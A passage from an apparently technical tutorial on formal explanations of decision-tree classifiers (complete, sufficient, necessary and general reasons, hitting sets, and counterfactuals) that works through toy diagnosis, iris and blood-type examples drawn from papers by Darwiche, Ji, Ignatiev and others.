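For Ben, we cross out "swollen glands" in the second. For Ana, there is nothing to cross out.

A similar shortcut, crossing out each path that contains a finding Ana doesn't have, fails on the formula that lists the two paths to strep. It removes the second path, which requires glands that are not swollen. Only "no cough AND swollen glands" remains, and the reason with her white patches is lost. Crossing out whole terms is safe if the list contains every prime implicant of the class, but computing that list can take a very long time.

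### Reading the complete reason off the tree

For decision trees, no separate class formula is necessary. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, derived a rule that builds the complete reason directly from the tree. It also works with more than two classes and with features that have more than two values. The rule gives each node a formula, starting at the leaves:

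- A leaf with the patient's diagnosis gets "true".
- A leaf with any other diagnosis gets "false".
- A node that tests a feature gets one part for each branch, joined with AND. For the branch that the patient follows, the part is the formula of the node below. For every other branch, it is the formula of the node below OR the patient's finding for the tested feature.

In symbols, if node T has branches to nodes T₁, T₂ and so on, its formula is

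Γ(T) = (Γ(T₁) ∨ ℓ₁) ∧ (Γ(T₂) ∨ ℓ₂) ∧ …

Here ℓⱼ is the patient's finding if that finding leads down a different branch of the node, and "false" otherwise. The formula at the root is the complete reason.

The rule treats every branch that the patient didn't take as a possible route to another diagnosis. Either her other findings guarantee the same diagnosis in that part of the tree, or her diagnosis depends on the finding that keeps her out of it.

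The table applies the rule to both patients, from the bottom of the tree to the top.

| Node | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| fever, below "no white patches" | false | false |
| white patches | true AND (false OR white patches) = white patches | true AND (false OR white patches) = white patches |
| swollen glands | true AND (white patches OR swollen glands) = swollen glands OR white patches | white patches AND (true OR no swollen glands) = white patches |
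| fever, below "cough" | false | false |
| cough (the root) | (swollen glands OR white patches) AND (false OR no cough) | white patches AND (false OR no cough) |

Both fever nodes get "false" because their leaves all carry other diagnoses. The last row simplifies to the complete reasons that we already know.

The complete reason differs from a path explanation at the glands node, where Ana's path ends. The rule also includes the branch she didn't take, which adds her white patches to the reason. For Ben, the redundant "no swollen glands" appears only in an OR with "true", so it disappears.

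### Why size and form matter

The rule visits each node once and adds at most one finding per branch, so its running time and the length of the formula are both at most proportional to the size of the tree. (Earlier, Darwiche and Hirth had a linear-time method for classifiers in the form of certain logical circuits. In hindsight, as Darwiche and Marquis point out, it was quantifying literals.)

The number of sufficient reasons has no such limit. Darwiche and Ji trained a tree with 231 nodes on the *gisette* dataset and tried to list all the sufficient reasons for 1,000 of its decisions. They gave up on 486 decisions after a minute each. The other 514 had about 3,300 sufficient reasons on average. For all 1,000 decisions, the complete reason is a formula no longer than a small multiple of the tree's size.

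Logical formulas are often hard to work with, and even deciding whether a general formula can be true may take impractically long. The complete reason is easier because it is *monotone*, which here means that each feature occurs only with the patient's own value. Ana's formula could contain "no cough" several times, but never "cough". Changing a finding in the formula from false to true can therefore never turn the formula from true to false.

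This makes it possible to answer some questions about all the sufficient reasons without listing them. A finding is in every sufficient reason exactly when the formula becomes false with that finding set to false and the patient's other findings set to true. For Ana, setting "no cough" to false makes the formula false, so both of her reasons contain it. Setting "swollen glands" to false leaves the formula true, so at least one reason doesn't contain it. A set of her findings guarantees the diagnosis exactly when the formula is true with those findings set to true and all the others set to false.

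Darwiche and Hirth use the same property to test whether a decision depends on a protected feature, such as ethnicity. The complete reason also gives the necessary reasons, which are its prime implicates and answer "Why not?" questions.

A formula can be short compared with the tree and still be too long for a person to understand. Darwiche acknowledges that some complete reasons are too complex for people to interpret. Ana could read hers, but a patient diagnosed by a tree with hundreds of nodes would probably prefer one sufficient reason or an answer to a specific question. For large trees, the complete reason is more useful as input to a program than as an explanation for a person to read.

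### Cutting numbers into intervals

The sore-throat tree treats fever as a yes-or-no feature, but a thermometer gives a number. Trees usually handle numbers by comparing them with thresholds. Darwiche and Ji illustrate this with a tree for a well-known dataset of iris flowers, which sorts the flowers into three species by the width and length of their petals in centimetres:

```
petal width ≤ 0.6?
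├─ yes → setosa
└─ no  → petal width ≤ 1.7?
         ├─ yes → petal length ≤ 4.9?
         │        ├─ yes → versicolor
         │        └─ no  → petal width ≤ 1.5?
         │                 ├─ yes → virginica
         │                 └─ no  → versicolor
         └─ no  → virginica
```

We can turn a numeric feature into one with a few values by cutting the number line at each threshold the tree uses for it. Petal width has three thresholds (0.6, 1.5 and 1.7), which give four intervals. Petal length has one, which gives two intervals. So the tree can distinguish at most eight kinds of flower, although there are infinitely many possible measurements. The conversion loses no information that the tree uses, because no test in the tree separates two values in the same interval, such as widths of 0.8 and 1.2.

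The tree classifies a flower with a petal width of 0.8 and a petal length of 5.3 as virginica. The rule gives the complete reason "width from 0.6 to 1.5 AND length over 4.9". The tree also classifies a flower of the same length with a width of 2.0 as virginica, but the complete reason for that flower is just "width over 1.7".

The tree tests width up to three times on one path. The rule allows this as long as each later test divides only the intervals still possible at that point. For example, the last width test separates 0.6–1.5 from 1.5–1.7. The flower with a width of 2.0 belongs to neither interval, so the rule adds no finding for it at that node.

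The complete reason for the narrower flower contains both of its findings, so it is no more general than the flower's own description. Yet the tree would also have output virginica if the petals had been wider than 1.7. The complete reason can't include that possibility because it may use only the interval that the flower is in, but a general reason can include it by combining intervals.

### Same diagnosis, same reason?

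The two irises belong to the same class but have different complete reasons. Darwiche and Ji call two instances *congruent* if the findings they share are enough to guarantee their class. These two flowers are not congruent. They share only a petal length over 4.9, which doesn't guarantee virginica, since a flower with petals that long and a width of 0.5 would be classified as setosa.

An instance satisfies the complete reason for Ben's diagnosis exactly when it is congruent with Ben's instance, so his complete reason describes everyone who gets the same diagnosis for a reason they share with him. Four of the six possible strep instances satisfy it, including his own. All six are congruent with Ana's instance.

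The paper's own example has three features, X, Y and Z, each with the values 1, 2 and 3. An instance is in the class if X is not 1 and at least one of two further conditions holds: Y is not 1, or X is 2 and Z is 1. Of the 27 possible instances, 13 are in the class. One of them is X = 2, Y = 2, Z = 1, and its complete reason is

X = 2 AND (Y = 2 OR Z = 1).

Four other instances satisfy this formula:

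- X = 2, Y = 2, Z = 2
- X = 2, Y = 2, Z = 3
- X = 2, Y = 1, Z = 1
- X = 2, Y = 3, Z = 1

Each instance that satisfies the formula shares enough values with the original to guarantee the class. By contrast, X = 3, Y = 2, Z = 1 is in the class but doesn't satisfy the formula. It shares Y = 2 and Z = 1 with the original, but these values don't guarantee the class, because X = 1, Y = 2, Z = 1 is outside it. So an instance can differ from the original in just one feature and still be in the class for a different reason.

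Congruence doesn't sort patients into separate groups. Ana is congruent with both Ben and the patient who has swollen glands but neither a cough nor white patches, even though those two are not congruent with each other. If a clinic tried to file each strep patient under one reason, Ana would belong under both Ben's reason and the other patient's.

### The same reasons from philosophy

A philosophical tradition that runs from Aristotle through Leibniz, Bolzano and Frege distinguishes proofs that only show *that* something is true from proofs that also show *why*. Logicians working in this tradition have developed a proof calculus, a system of formal rules in which the premises of each step are the reasons why its conclusion is true. An adapted version of this calculus yields all the sufficient reasons for a decision and nothing else.

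For Ana, the calculus breaks the strep formula into simpler statements. It can work on the inner part of a formula first, so it begins with "swollen glands OR white patches". This produces "no cough AND swollen glands" and "no cough AND white patches", which are then broken into single findings. Retracing these steps and collecting the findings gives Ana two sufficient reasons. For Ben, "no cough AND swollen glands" is false. The calculus records this as a condition, and the explanation uses only "no cough AND white patches".

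The agreement is some evidence that sufficient reasons are more than a convenient technical definition. The calculus works inside formulas and records the alternatives that fail. These two features make the result possible, and their motivations were purely philosophical. But part of the agreement comes from the adaptation. The procedure prescribes an order for the steps and applies the minimality requirement from computer science, discarding any set of findings that contains a smaller one. And at least one other recent philosophical logic of explanation lacks the two features and can't recover all the sufficient reasons.

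The calculus also differs from the computer scientists' approach in that two equivalent class formulas can have different explanations. The intermediate steps of a derivation depend on how the formula is written, though equivalent formulas lead to the same sufficient reasons.

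## Why were the other diagnoses not given?

Ana expected the tree to diagnose flu. To learn why it didn't, she needs a necessary reason, which is a minimal set of her findings that can change the diagnosis if all of them change in the right way. Her diagnosis has two, {no cough} and {swollen glands, white patches}. Changing all the findings in either set, and nothing else, would change the diagnosis to flu.

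### Two definitions of the same sets

Darwiche and Ji define necessary reasons through the complete reason. Ana's complete reason, no cough AND (swollen glands OR white patches), has two requirements. Each requirement is a prime implicate of the formula, and the findings in it form a necessary reason. Either swollen glands or white patches is enough to meet the second requirement, so both have to change for it to fail. Ben's complete reason, no cough AND white patches, has two requirements with one finding each, so his necessary reasons are {no cough} and {white patches}.

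Two years earlier, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, had defined the same sets without using the complete reason. They called them contrastive explanations, after the observation in social science that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. In symbols, a set C of features can change the diagnosis of patient v if

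κ(x) ≠ κ(v) for at least one instance x that has the same values as v for all the features outside C.

A contrastive explanation is a set of findings that, if changed, can change the diagnosis, and that contains no smaller set that can. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) still uses this definition and encodes it in a few lines of a logic program. The program lets some of the findings vary, requires that both classes be reachable, and minimizes the number of findings that vary.

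Darwiche and Ji proved that the two definitions always give the same sets. Joining any set C of Ana's findings with OR gives a clause, which is an implicate of her complete reason if the complete reason can't be true while every finding in C is false. Because the complete reason is monotone, it is enough to check the case in which all her other findings are true. If the complete reason is false even then, her other findings don't guarantee strep, so some patient who shares them gets a different diagnosis, which is what it means for C to be able to change the diagnosis. Removing literals from the clause until it is prime corresponds to removing findings from C until it is minimal.

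### Reading necessary reasons off the leaves

For a decision tree there is a more direct method, which Audemard and colleagues describe for trees with two classes. For each leaf with a different diagnosis, collect the patient's findings that block the way to it, meaning those that conflict with a condition on the path. Then discard every set that contains another one. The sore-throat tree has four leaves that don't carry strep:

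| Path to the leaf | Diagnosis | What blocks Ana | What blocks Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| cough, fever | flu | no cough | no cough |
| cough, no fever | cold | no cough, fever | no cough, fever |
| no cough, no swollen glands, no white patches, fever | flu | swollen glands, white patches | white patches |
| no cough, no swollen glands, no white patches, no fever | cold | swollen glands, white patches, fever | white patches, fever |

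For Ana, {no cough, fever} is removed because it contains {no cough}, and {swollen glands, white patches, fever} is removed because it contains {swollen glands, white patches}. This leaves her two necessary reasons, {no cough} and {swollen glands, white patches}. The same step leaves {no cough} and {white patches} for Ben.

Any patient whose diagnosis differs from Ana's must end at one of the four leaves, and so must differ from Ana in every finding that blocks her from that leaf. Conversely, if we change only the findings that block Ana from a leaf, giving them the values that the path requires, she reaches that leaf. So changing the findings in any set in the table can change the diagnosis, and any other set of findings that can do so contains one of these sets.

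The method produces one set per leaf, so a patient can't have more necessary reasons than the tree has leaves with other diagnoses. Darwiche and Ji proved this bound, which sharpens an earlier result that the number grows at most in proportion to the size of the tree. The actual number is often lower. Audemard and colleagues use a small tree that separates Cattleya orchids from other orchids by four features: fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers, and sympodial growth (in which each new shoot grows from the base of an older one). The tree has seven leaves for "not Cattleya". For a plant with all four features, only three of the seven blocking sets are minimal:

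- {sympodial growth}
- {fragrant flowers, one or two leaves}
- {fragrant flowers, large flowers}

No such bound holds for sufficient reasons.

Like the greedy algorithm for sufficient reasons, the leaf-by-leaf method assumes that every path fits at least one instance. If a path required an age both under 30 and over 50, the method could give {age 40} as a necessary reason for a 40-year-old, although no change of age would lead to that path's leaf.

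Looking only at the patient's own path is also risky. Ana's path tests for a cough and swollen glands. Changing the cough finding would change her diagnosis, but if her glands were not swollen, she would go on to the white-patches node and still be diagnosed with strep. Izza and colleagues study explanations that may use only some of the features, with the rest free to vary. With only the features on Ana's path, the necessary reasons become {no cough} and {swollen glands}. They proved that every restricted set of this kind is part of a full necessary reason, as {swollen glands} is part of {swollen glands, white patches}. The path can therefore include findings that matter but leave out part of the change Ana would need for a different diagnosis.

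### Why not flu, and why not a cold?

So far, any diagnosis other than strep has counted as a change. If Ana asks about a particular diagnosis, she needs a targeted necessary reason, which is a minimal set of findings whose change can lead to that diagnosis. To find these reasons, we keep only the rows for that diagnosis in the existing table of leaves, then discard any set that contains another.

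| Ana's question | Targeted necessary reasons |
|---|---|
| Why not flu? | {no cough}; {swollen glands, white patches} |
| Why not a cold? | {no cough, fever}; {swollen glands, white patches, fever} |

The untargeted reason {no cough} would be a poor answer to her question about a cold, because adding only a cough leads to flu.

The mistake could be more serious with other classifiers. Darwiche gives the example of a classifier that approves a large loan, approves a small loan or declines the application. An applicant who got a small loan probably wants to know how she could have got a large one. An ordinary necessary reason guarantees only that some change to its findings leads to a different decision, which might be to decline her application.

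Targeted reasons also have a complete reason behind them. To explain why Ana's diagnosis is not a cold, we merge strep and flu into a single class, "not a cold". The rule for reading the complete reason off the tree then needs only one adjustment: the cold leaves get "false" and all the other leaves get "true". For Ana the result is

(no cough OR fever) AND (swollen glands OR white patches OR fever),

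which simplifies to

fever OR (no cough AND (swollen glands OR white patches)).

Her fever alone rules out a cold, since the tree never outputs "cold" for a patient with a fever. But her fever plays no part in why the tree chose strep. This looks contradictory, because choosing strep involves ruling out a cold.

The explanation is that strep means "not flu AND not a cold", and the complete reason for an AND is the AND of the complete reasons. Ana's complete reason for strep therefore starts out with four requirements:

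- no cough
- swollen glands OR white patches
- no cough OR fever
- swollen glands OR white patches OR fever

Both requirements that mention fever are redundant and can be removed. Anyone who satisfies "no cough" also satisfies "no cough OR fever", and anyone with swollen glands or white patches also satisfies the longest requirement. In the tree, each cold leaf is next to a flu leaf, and only the fever test separates them. The findings that rule out flu for Ana therefore also rule out a cold, whether or not she has a fever.

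Ignatiev and colleagues describe another way to find a targeted reason. It works without a tree, as long as a program can check whether the desired outcome is still possible once some of the findings are fixed. At first every finding is free to change. The algorithm then tries to fix each finding in turn at the patient's own value, and frees it again if the outcome becomes impossible. Suppose Ana asks about a cold and the algorithm begins with "no cough". It can fix this finding because some patients without a cough are diagnosed with a cold. It can't also fix swollen glands or white patches, since either would then make the diagnosis strep, and it can't fix fever, which rules out a cold. The result is the set of findings that remain free, {swollen glands, white patches, fever}. If the algorithm begins with the glands and the white patches instead, it can fix both, and the result is {no cough,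 fever}.

### From one kind of reason to the other

Sufficient and necessary reasons answer different questions, but each kind determines the other through *hitting sets*. A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set in the collection. It is minimal if removing any one of its members would stop it from being a hitting set.

Ana's necessary reasons are {no cough} and {swollen glands, white patches}. A set that hits both must contain "no cough" and at least one of "swollen glands" and "white patches". Including both of the latter would be redundant, so the minimal hitting sets are {no cough, swollen glands} and {no cough, white patches}, which are her sufficient reasons.

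The minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons are likewise the necessary reasons. "No cough" occurs in both sufficient reasons, so it hits both by itself. Without it, the only way to hit both is to take swollen glands from one and white patches from the other. The two necessary reasons are therefore {no cough} and {swollen glands, white patches}. For the orchid with three necessary reasons, the sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets of those three, {fragrant flowers, sympodial growth} and {one or two leaves, large flowers, sympodial growth}.

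Izza and colleagues give a short proof. A set S of findings guarantees the diagnosis exactly when no change to the findings outside S can alter it. This means that no necessary reason lies entirely outside S, so S contains at least one finding from each necessary reason. The sets that guarantee the diagnosis are therefore the hitting sets of the necessary reasons, and the minimal ones are the sufficient reasons. The proof of the converse is the same, with the roles of sufficient and necessary reasons exchanged.

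Ignatiev and colleagues derived the hitting-set result from Raymond Reiter's 1987 logical theory of how to find the faulty parts of a malfunctioning system. They treat explanation as repairing a contradiction. Ana's four findings contradict the statement "the tree's diagnosis is not strep". A sufficient reason is a minimal group of findings that still contradicts the statement, and a necessary reason is a minimal group that one must withdraw to remove the contradiction. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) describes the hitting-set result as instrumental for listing both kinds of explanation.

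The necessary reasons with a single finding are exactly the necessary features. Every sufficient reason must hit such a necessary reason, so it must contain that finding. Conversely, a finding that occurs in every sufficient reason hits them all by itself. Ana has one such finding, "no cough", and Ben has two, "no cough" and "white patches".

Ignatiev and colleagues looked for these single findings in a model that tries to tell real images of handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. The model combined 100 trees and classified 80% of the test images correctly. For a real image of the digit 6, they found many single pixels that could change the output, including some at the edges, where one wouldn't expect much information about a 6. Generated images often had a few grey pixels there, but real ones rarely did. The researchers concluded that the model was using this defect to recognize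 fakes.

Taken together, the sufficient reasons also contain the same findings as the necessary reasons. Each sufficient reason is minimal, so removing any finding from it would leave it sharing no finding with at least one necessary reason. That necessary reason must contain the removed finding. The same argument works with the two kinds of reason swapped. Ana's fever is in none of her sufficient reasons, so it can't be in any of her untargeted necessary reasons either.

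Ignatiev and colleagues warn that targeted reasons need more care. The minimal hitting sets of Ana's reasons for "Why not a cold?" are {fever}, {no cough, swollen glands} and {no cough, white patches}. Each is a sufficient reason for "not a cold", but {fever} doesn't guarantee strep.

### What "necessary" promises

Every feature in the sore-throat tree has two values, so a finding can change in only one way. Changing every finding in a necessary reason, and nothing else, therefore always changes the diagnosis, while changing only some of them never does.

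With more than two values, the promise is weaker. Darwiche states it as follows: at least one way of changing the whole set changes the decision, and no part of that change would be enough. An example from Darwiche and Ji concerns a college applicant with an SAT score below 1450 and a medium grade average (GPA), who failed both the essay and the interview. The classifier rejects the application, and this decision has three necessary reasons:

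- {failed interview}
- {SAT below 1450, failed essay}
- {medium GPA, failed essay}

The GPA can be low, medium or high. With a successful essay, the applicant would be admitted if the GPA were high but still rejected if it were low, even though both findings in the third set would have changed.

The rejection would then have a different justification, however. The original applicant and the one with a low GPA share an SAT score below 1450 and a failed interview, and these two findings don't guarantee rejection. In the terms of the previous section, the two applicants are not congruent. This is the sense in which a necessary reason is always necessary. An instance must keep at least one finding from each necessary reason if it is to get the same decision for a reason it shares with the original. (General necessary reasons, which Ji and Darwiche introduced for features with several values,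 exclude the changes that don't work.)

The promise also applies only if the patient's other findings stay the same. {White patches} is a necessary reason for Ben's diagnosis, and without the patches the tree would output flu. But if his white patches disappeared and his glands swelled, the tree would still output strep, because of his glands.

Two changes can even cancel each other out. Darwiche and Hirth give an example equivalent to a classifier that outputs "yes" if Z is true and X and Y have the same value. Suppose all three are true. Changing either X or Y alone gives "no", but changing both gives "yes".

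*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) defines necessary reasons more strictly. A set of findings is a necessary reason only if *every* way of changing all of them changes the class. The paper's example is a classifier that suggests where to take a friend. It suggests the beach if the weather is hot. It suggests the mountains if the weather is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise, it suggests the cinema.

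Suppose it is freezing and the friend likes reading, so the suggestion is the cinema. By Darwiche and Ji's definition there are two necessary reasons, {freezing} and {reading}, because hot weather would lead to the beach and a love of skiing would lead to the mountains. By the stricter definition there are none, because the suggestion would still be the cinema if only the weather changed to mild, or if only the friend's interest changed to climbing. Changing both findings doesn't always change the suggestion either, because a friend who likes skiing would still be sent to the cinema in mild weather.

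Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always return an explanation made up of the instance's own findings and also ensure that every change to those findings changes the class. A method can either keep this guarantee and sometimes give no explanation, or make a weaker guarantee and always give one (unless the classifier gives everyone the same output). The weaker guarantee seems more useful to someone who wants a different outcome, as long as the explanation includes a change that works. The rejected applicant needs to be told "a high GPA", because "a different GPA" could mean a low one.

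### Counterfactual explanations

Explanations that include the new values, such as "if you had had a cough, the diagnosis would have been flu", are usually called counterfactual explanations. Most methods for producing them look for the closest input with a different outcome, but differ in how they measure closeness.

Darwiche and Ji compare necessary reasons with one such definition, from a 2020 paper by Audemard, Koriche and Marquis, in which distance is the number of features whose values differ. If all the features have two values, these counterfactual explanations correspond one to one with the shortest necessary reasons. The closest instance to Ana's with another diagnosis differs only in having a cough, which corresponds to the necessary reason {no cough}. The closest one with a cold diagnosis has a cough and no fever, which corresponds to {no cough, fever}.

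A method that returns only the closest alternative would leave out {swollen glands, white patches}, because this set requires two changes and a cough requires only one. But Ana might most want to know about this set if she doubts the doctor's examination. It shows that the diagnosis would still be strep if the doctor were wrong about either her glands or her tonsils, but would change if the doctor were wrong about both.

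The terminology is unsettled. Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, treat "contrastive explanation", "counterfactual explanation" and "necessary reason" as names for the same thing. Ji and Darwiche point out that some definitions of counterfactual explanation cover only the shortest necessary reasons, while others include all necessary reasons as a special case. Amgoud and Cooper use "necessary reason" only for the findings that have to change, and "sufficient reason" for the new values that lead to a different class. In their terms, "cough" is a sufficient reason in Ana's case, even though she has no cough and having one would prevent a strep diagnosis.

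Geibinger and colleagues' more substantial objection is that a necessary reason identifies what would have to change, but doesn't explain why the other diagnosis would follow. They draw on the philosopher Peter Lipton, who argued that an answer to "Why P and not Q?" should contrast the causes of P with the absence of corresponding causes of Q. Their alternative has three parts: what is true of the actual case, what would be true in the other case, and a shared context. The actual finding and the context together must guarantee P, and the alternative finding and the context together must guarantee Q. They choose the shortest such answer and, if several are equally short, one with as much as possible in the shared context.

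For Ana's question "Why strep and not flu?", one answer of this kind is:

- actual case: no cough
- other case: cough
- shared context: swollen glands and fever

When a patient has swollen glands and a fever, the diagnosis is always strep if she has no cough and flu if she has one. The necessary reason {no cough} is shorter, but it omits the fever, which is why a cough would lead to flu and not to a cold. The objection to this omission is fair, at least for people who want to understand the alternative as well as how to reach it. Still, the two approaches are closely related. Geibinger and colleagues also define a version that finds the smallest change to a fully described case, and they show that its answers correspond to the shortest contrastive explanations.

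### Other uses of the word

The most confusing conflict in terminology is between papers from the same research group. In 2020, Darwiche and Hirth called a sufficient reason the "necessary reason" if it was the only one, because every finding in it is then a necessary feature. By that definition, Ana's diagnosis has no necessary reason. Darwiche and Ji gave the term its current meaning in 2022.

The table compares the main uses of "necessary" for the two patients. Amgoud and Cooper's *global* necessary reasons are sets of findings that every instance in the class has.

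| Term | Used by | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary reason (can change the diagnosis, minimal) | Darwiche and Ji | {no cough}; {swollen glands, white patches} | {no cough}; {white patches} |
| Necessary reason (sole sufficient reason) | Darwiche and Hirth | none | {no cough, white patches} |
| Necessary reason for one instance (every change works) | Amgoud and Cooper | ten sets, including {no cough} and {no cough, fever} | ten sets, including {white patches} and {white patches, fever} |
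| Global necessary reason | Amgoud and Cooper | {no cough} | {no cough} |
| Necessary feature (in every sufficient reason) | Audemard and colleagues | no cough | no cough; white patches |

Amgoud and Cooper's definition for one instance gives ten sets because it doesn't require them to be minimal. Each feature has two values, so there is one set for each of the ten possible instances that the tree doesn't diagnose with strep. Each set contains the patient's findings that differ from the corresponding instance.

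## What changes when a finding can take more than two values?

The features in the sore-throat tree have two values each, but blood type has four. A sufficient reason that includes "blood type A" leaves open whether type B would have done just as well, and a necessary reason that includes it leaves open which other types would change the diagnosis. Ji and Darwiche introduced *general reasons*, which can mention sets of values, to settle both questions. (If all features have two values, general reasons are the same as the simple ones described so far, so nothing changes for Ana and Ben.)

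Their example is a patient, Susan, who is at least 55, has blood type A and is overweight. A decision tree uses age, blood type and weight to predict whether patients are susceptible to a certain disease. Both this tree and a variant of it output yes for Susan. The table shows the outputs of both trees for patients aged at least 55. If Susan were younger but otherwise the same, both trees would output no.

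| Tree and weight | Type A | Type B | Type AB | Type O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tree, underweight | yes | yes | yes | no |
| First tree, normal weight | yes | yes | no | no |
| First tree, overweight | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Second tree, underweight | yes | no | no | yes |
| Second tree, normal weight | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Second tree, overweight | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Susan has the same two sufficient reasons in both trees, {at least 55, type A} and {at least 55, overweight}. In the first tree, she would get the same diagnosis with type B instead of type A, whatever her weight. In the second tree, this is true of type O. The trees disagree about five of the twelve kinds of older patient, but no one could detect this from Susan's sufficient reasons.

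### Loosening a sufficient reason

A general sufficient reason is a list of conditions. Each condition names a feature and a set of values for it that includes the patient's own, such as "type A or B". The list has to meet two requirements:

1. The conditions together guarantee the decision, and the guarantee fails if we add a value to any condition or drop a condition.
2. No other list that meets the first requirement uses only some of the same features.

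In the first tree, Susan's general sufficient reasons are {at least 55, type A or B} and {at least 55, overweight}. In the second, they are {at least 55, type A or O} and {at least 55, normal weight or overweight}.

The first tree shows why the second requirement is needed. The list {at least 55, underweight or overweight, type A, B or AB} guarantees a yes, and we can't loosen it. Adding normal weight would admit normal-weight patients with type AB, and adding type O would admit underweight patients with type O. So the list meets the first requirement, but it fails the second. If we replace each condition with Susan's own finding, we get all three of her findings, and these are not a minimal set because her weight is irrelevant given her age and blood type.

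The second requirement prevents this. Ji and Darwiche proved that replacing the conditions in the general sufficient reasons with the patient's own findings gives exactly the simple sufficient reasons. A 2020 proposal by Arthur Choi and colleagues, including Darwiche, had only the first requirement, so it allowed redundant lists like the one above.

### Changes that always work

Susan's simple necessary reasons, {at least 55} and {type A, overweight}, are also the same in both trees. There are six ways to change both findings in the second set, since there are two other weights and three other blood types. Because the set is a simple necessary reason, at least one of the six changes must alter the decision, but not all of them need to.

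In the first tree, three combinations of weight and blood type give Susan a no: underweight with type O, and normal weight with type AB or O. In the second tree, two do: underweight with type B or AB. No combination works in both trees, even though the necessary reason is the same.

A general necessary reason is also a list of conditions that the patient meets, but it gives a stronger guarantee. If her findings change so that *all* the conditions fail, and her other findings stay the same, the decision always changes. The conditions must be as narrow as possible, so that the list covers as many decision-changing findings as it can. As before, no other list of this kind may use only some of the same features.

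Let Δ be the class formula, σ the conditions joined with OR, and r the patient's findings for the features that σ doesn't mention. For a simple necessary reason, r ∧ ¬σ must not guarantee Δ, and for a general necessary reason, it must guarantee ¬Δ.

Susan has three general necessary reasons in the first tree:

- {at least 55}
- {type A, B or AB; overweight}
- {type A or B; underweight or overweight}

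The second fails if she has type O and is not overweight. The third fails if she has a normal weight and type AB or O. Together they cover the three combinations that work and none of the three that don't. In the second tree, her general necessary reasons are {at least 55} and {type A or O; normal weight or overweight}. The latter fails only if she is underweight with type B or AB.

Replacing the conditions with Susan's own findings again gives the simple necessary reasons. The hitting-set relationship between sufficient and necessary reasons therefore still holds for the features that the reasons mention. Every general sufficient reason for Susan's diagnosis uses her age and either her blood type or her weight.

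### The general reason

Simple reasons come from the complete reason, which may use only the patient's own findings. The general reason is defined in the same way, except that it may use any condition that the patient meets. Susan's complete reason in both trees is

at least 55 AND (type A OR overweight).

Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, which extends the method to random forests, write out her general reason in the first tree. It has three requirements:

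1. at least 55
2. (type A, B or AB) OR (normal weight or overweight)
3. (type A or B) OR (underweight or overweight)

One can compute a general reason from the class formula with the *selection operator*. For a value x of some feature, it is

∀̄x·Δ = Δ AND (Δ|x),

where Δ|x is the class formula with that feature set to x. A patient satisfies the result if she is in the class and would still be in it if she had the value x. Applying the operator to all of Susan's values, in any order, gives her general reason.

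The general reason covers every member of the class who would stay in it whichever of her findings we changed to match Susan's. The complete reason is stricter and covers only those who would stay in the class however we changed the findings that differ from Susan's. In the first tree, an underweight patient over 55 with type AB satisfies the general reason, because the answer is still yes if we give her type A, Susan's weight or both. She doesn't satisfy the complete reason, because the answer would be no if she had type O.

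A general reason can be so broad that it is hardly specific to the patient. Susan's, in the first tree, covers every patient of at least 55 who gets a yes. Darwiche discusses a tree with the same pattern of answers, with diabetes in place of age. For an overweight patient with diabetes and type A, the general reason is equivalent to the whole class formula, which he dismisses as a trivial answer when he defines the complete reason. For an underweight patient with the same blood type, it is narrower because it leaves out overweight patients with type O, who would no longer be in the class if they were underweight. The general sufficient and necessary reasons are more useful to a patient than the general reason they come from.

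### Reading it off the tree

For a decision tree, the rule that builds the complete reason needs only one change. At each branch that the patient doesn't take, the rule now adds as alternatives all the values that don't lead down that branch, instead of only her own finding. The formula is still Γ(T) = (Γ(T₁) ∨ ℓ₁) ∧ (Γ(T₂) ∨ ℓ₂) ∧ …, but ℓⱼ is now the set of these values for branch j. If the patient's own value leads down branch j, ℓⱼ is "false", as before.

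The iris with a petal width of 0.8 and length of 5.3 shows the difference. Its complete reason for virginica was "width from 0.6 to 1.5 AND length over 4.9". The table shows the new rule applied from the bottom of the tree to the top.

| Node | Formula |
|---|---|
| width ≤ 1.5? | width outside 1.5–1.7 |
| length ≤ 4.9? | length over 4.9 AND width outside 1.5–1.7 |
| width ≤ 1.7? | length over 4.9 AND width outside 1.5–1.7 |
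| width ≤ 0.6? (the root) | length over 4.9 AND width outside 1.5–1.7 AND width over 0.6 |

The general reason is therefore "length over 4.9 AND width either from 0.6 to 1.5 or over 1.7". It includes the wider flowers that the complete reason had to leave out.

Extracting the general necessary reasons takes a further step, because the requirements in the formula may not be as narrow as possible. Ji and Darwiche combine the requirements in pairs. For one feature, they keep only the values that both requirements allow, and for the other features they pool the values. For example, Susan's second and third requirements both allow overweight, and pooling their blood types gives A, B and AB. The result, "(type A, B or AB) OR overweight", is narrower than the second requirement and replaces it. The program repeats this until no new requirements appear, discarding any requirement that has all of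 another requirement's features plus at least one more.

### Measurements cut into intervals

General reasons make the most difference for numeric findings such as blood pressure, where a simple reason can include only the interval that contains the patient's reading. Every extra threshold in the tree narrows the intervals, even if it doesn't affect her diagnosis. Darwiche reports random forests in which a single feature ends up with thousands of values.

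Ji and Darwiche give an example with age and body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. The tree answers yes for three groups:

- under 18 with a BMI of at least 30
- from 18 to under 40 with a BMI of at least 27
- 40 or over with a BMI of at least 25

A patient aged 42 with a BMI of 28 gets a yes. The only simple sufficient reason is {40 or over, BMI from 27 to under 30}, which restates the patient's two intervals. Even the patient's path through the tree is more informative, because it requires only an age of 40 or over and a BMI of at least 25. The general sufficient reasons are {40 or over, BMI at least 25}, which matches that path, and {18 or over, BMI at least 27}, which matches no path in the tree.

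The simple necessary reasons are {40 or over} and {BMI from 27 to under 30}. The second could mislead the patient, because a BMI of 32 is outside that range but still gets a yes. The general necessary reasons are {18 or over} and {BMI at least 25}. At age 42, any BMI below 25 gets a no.

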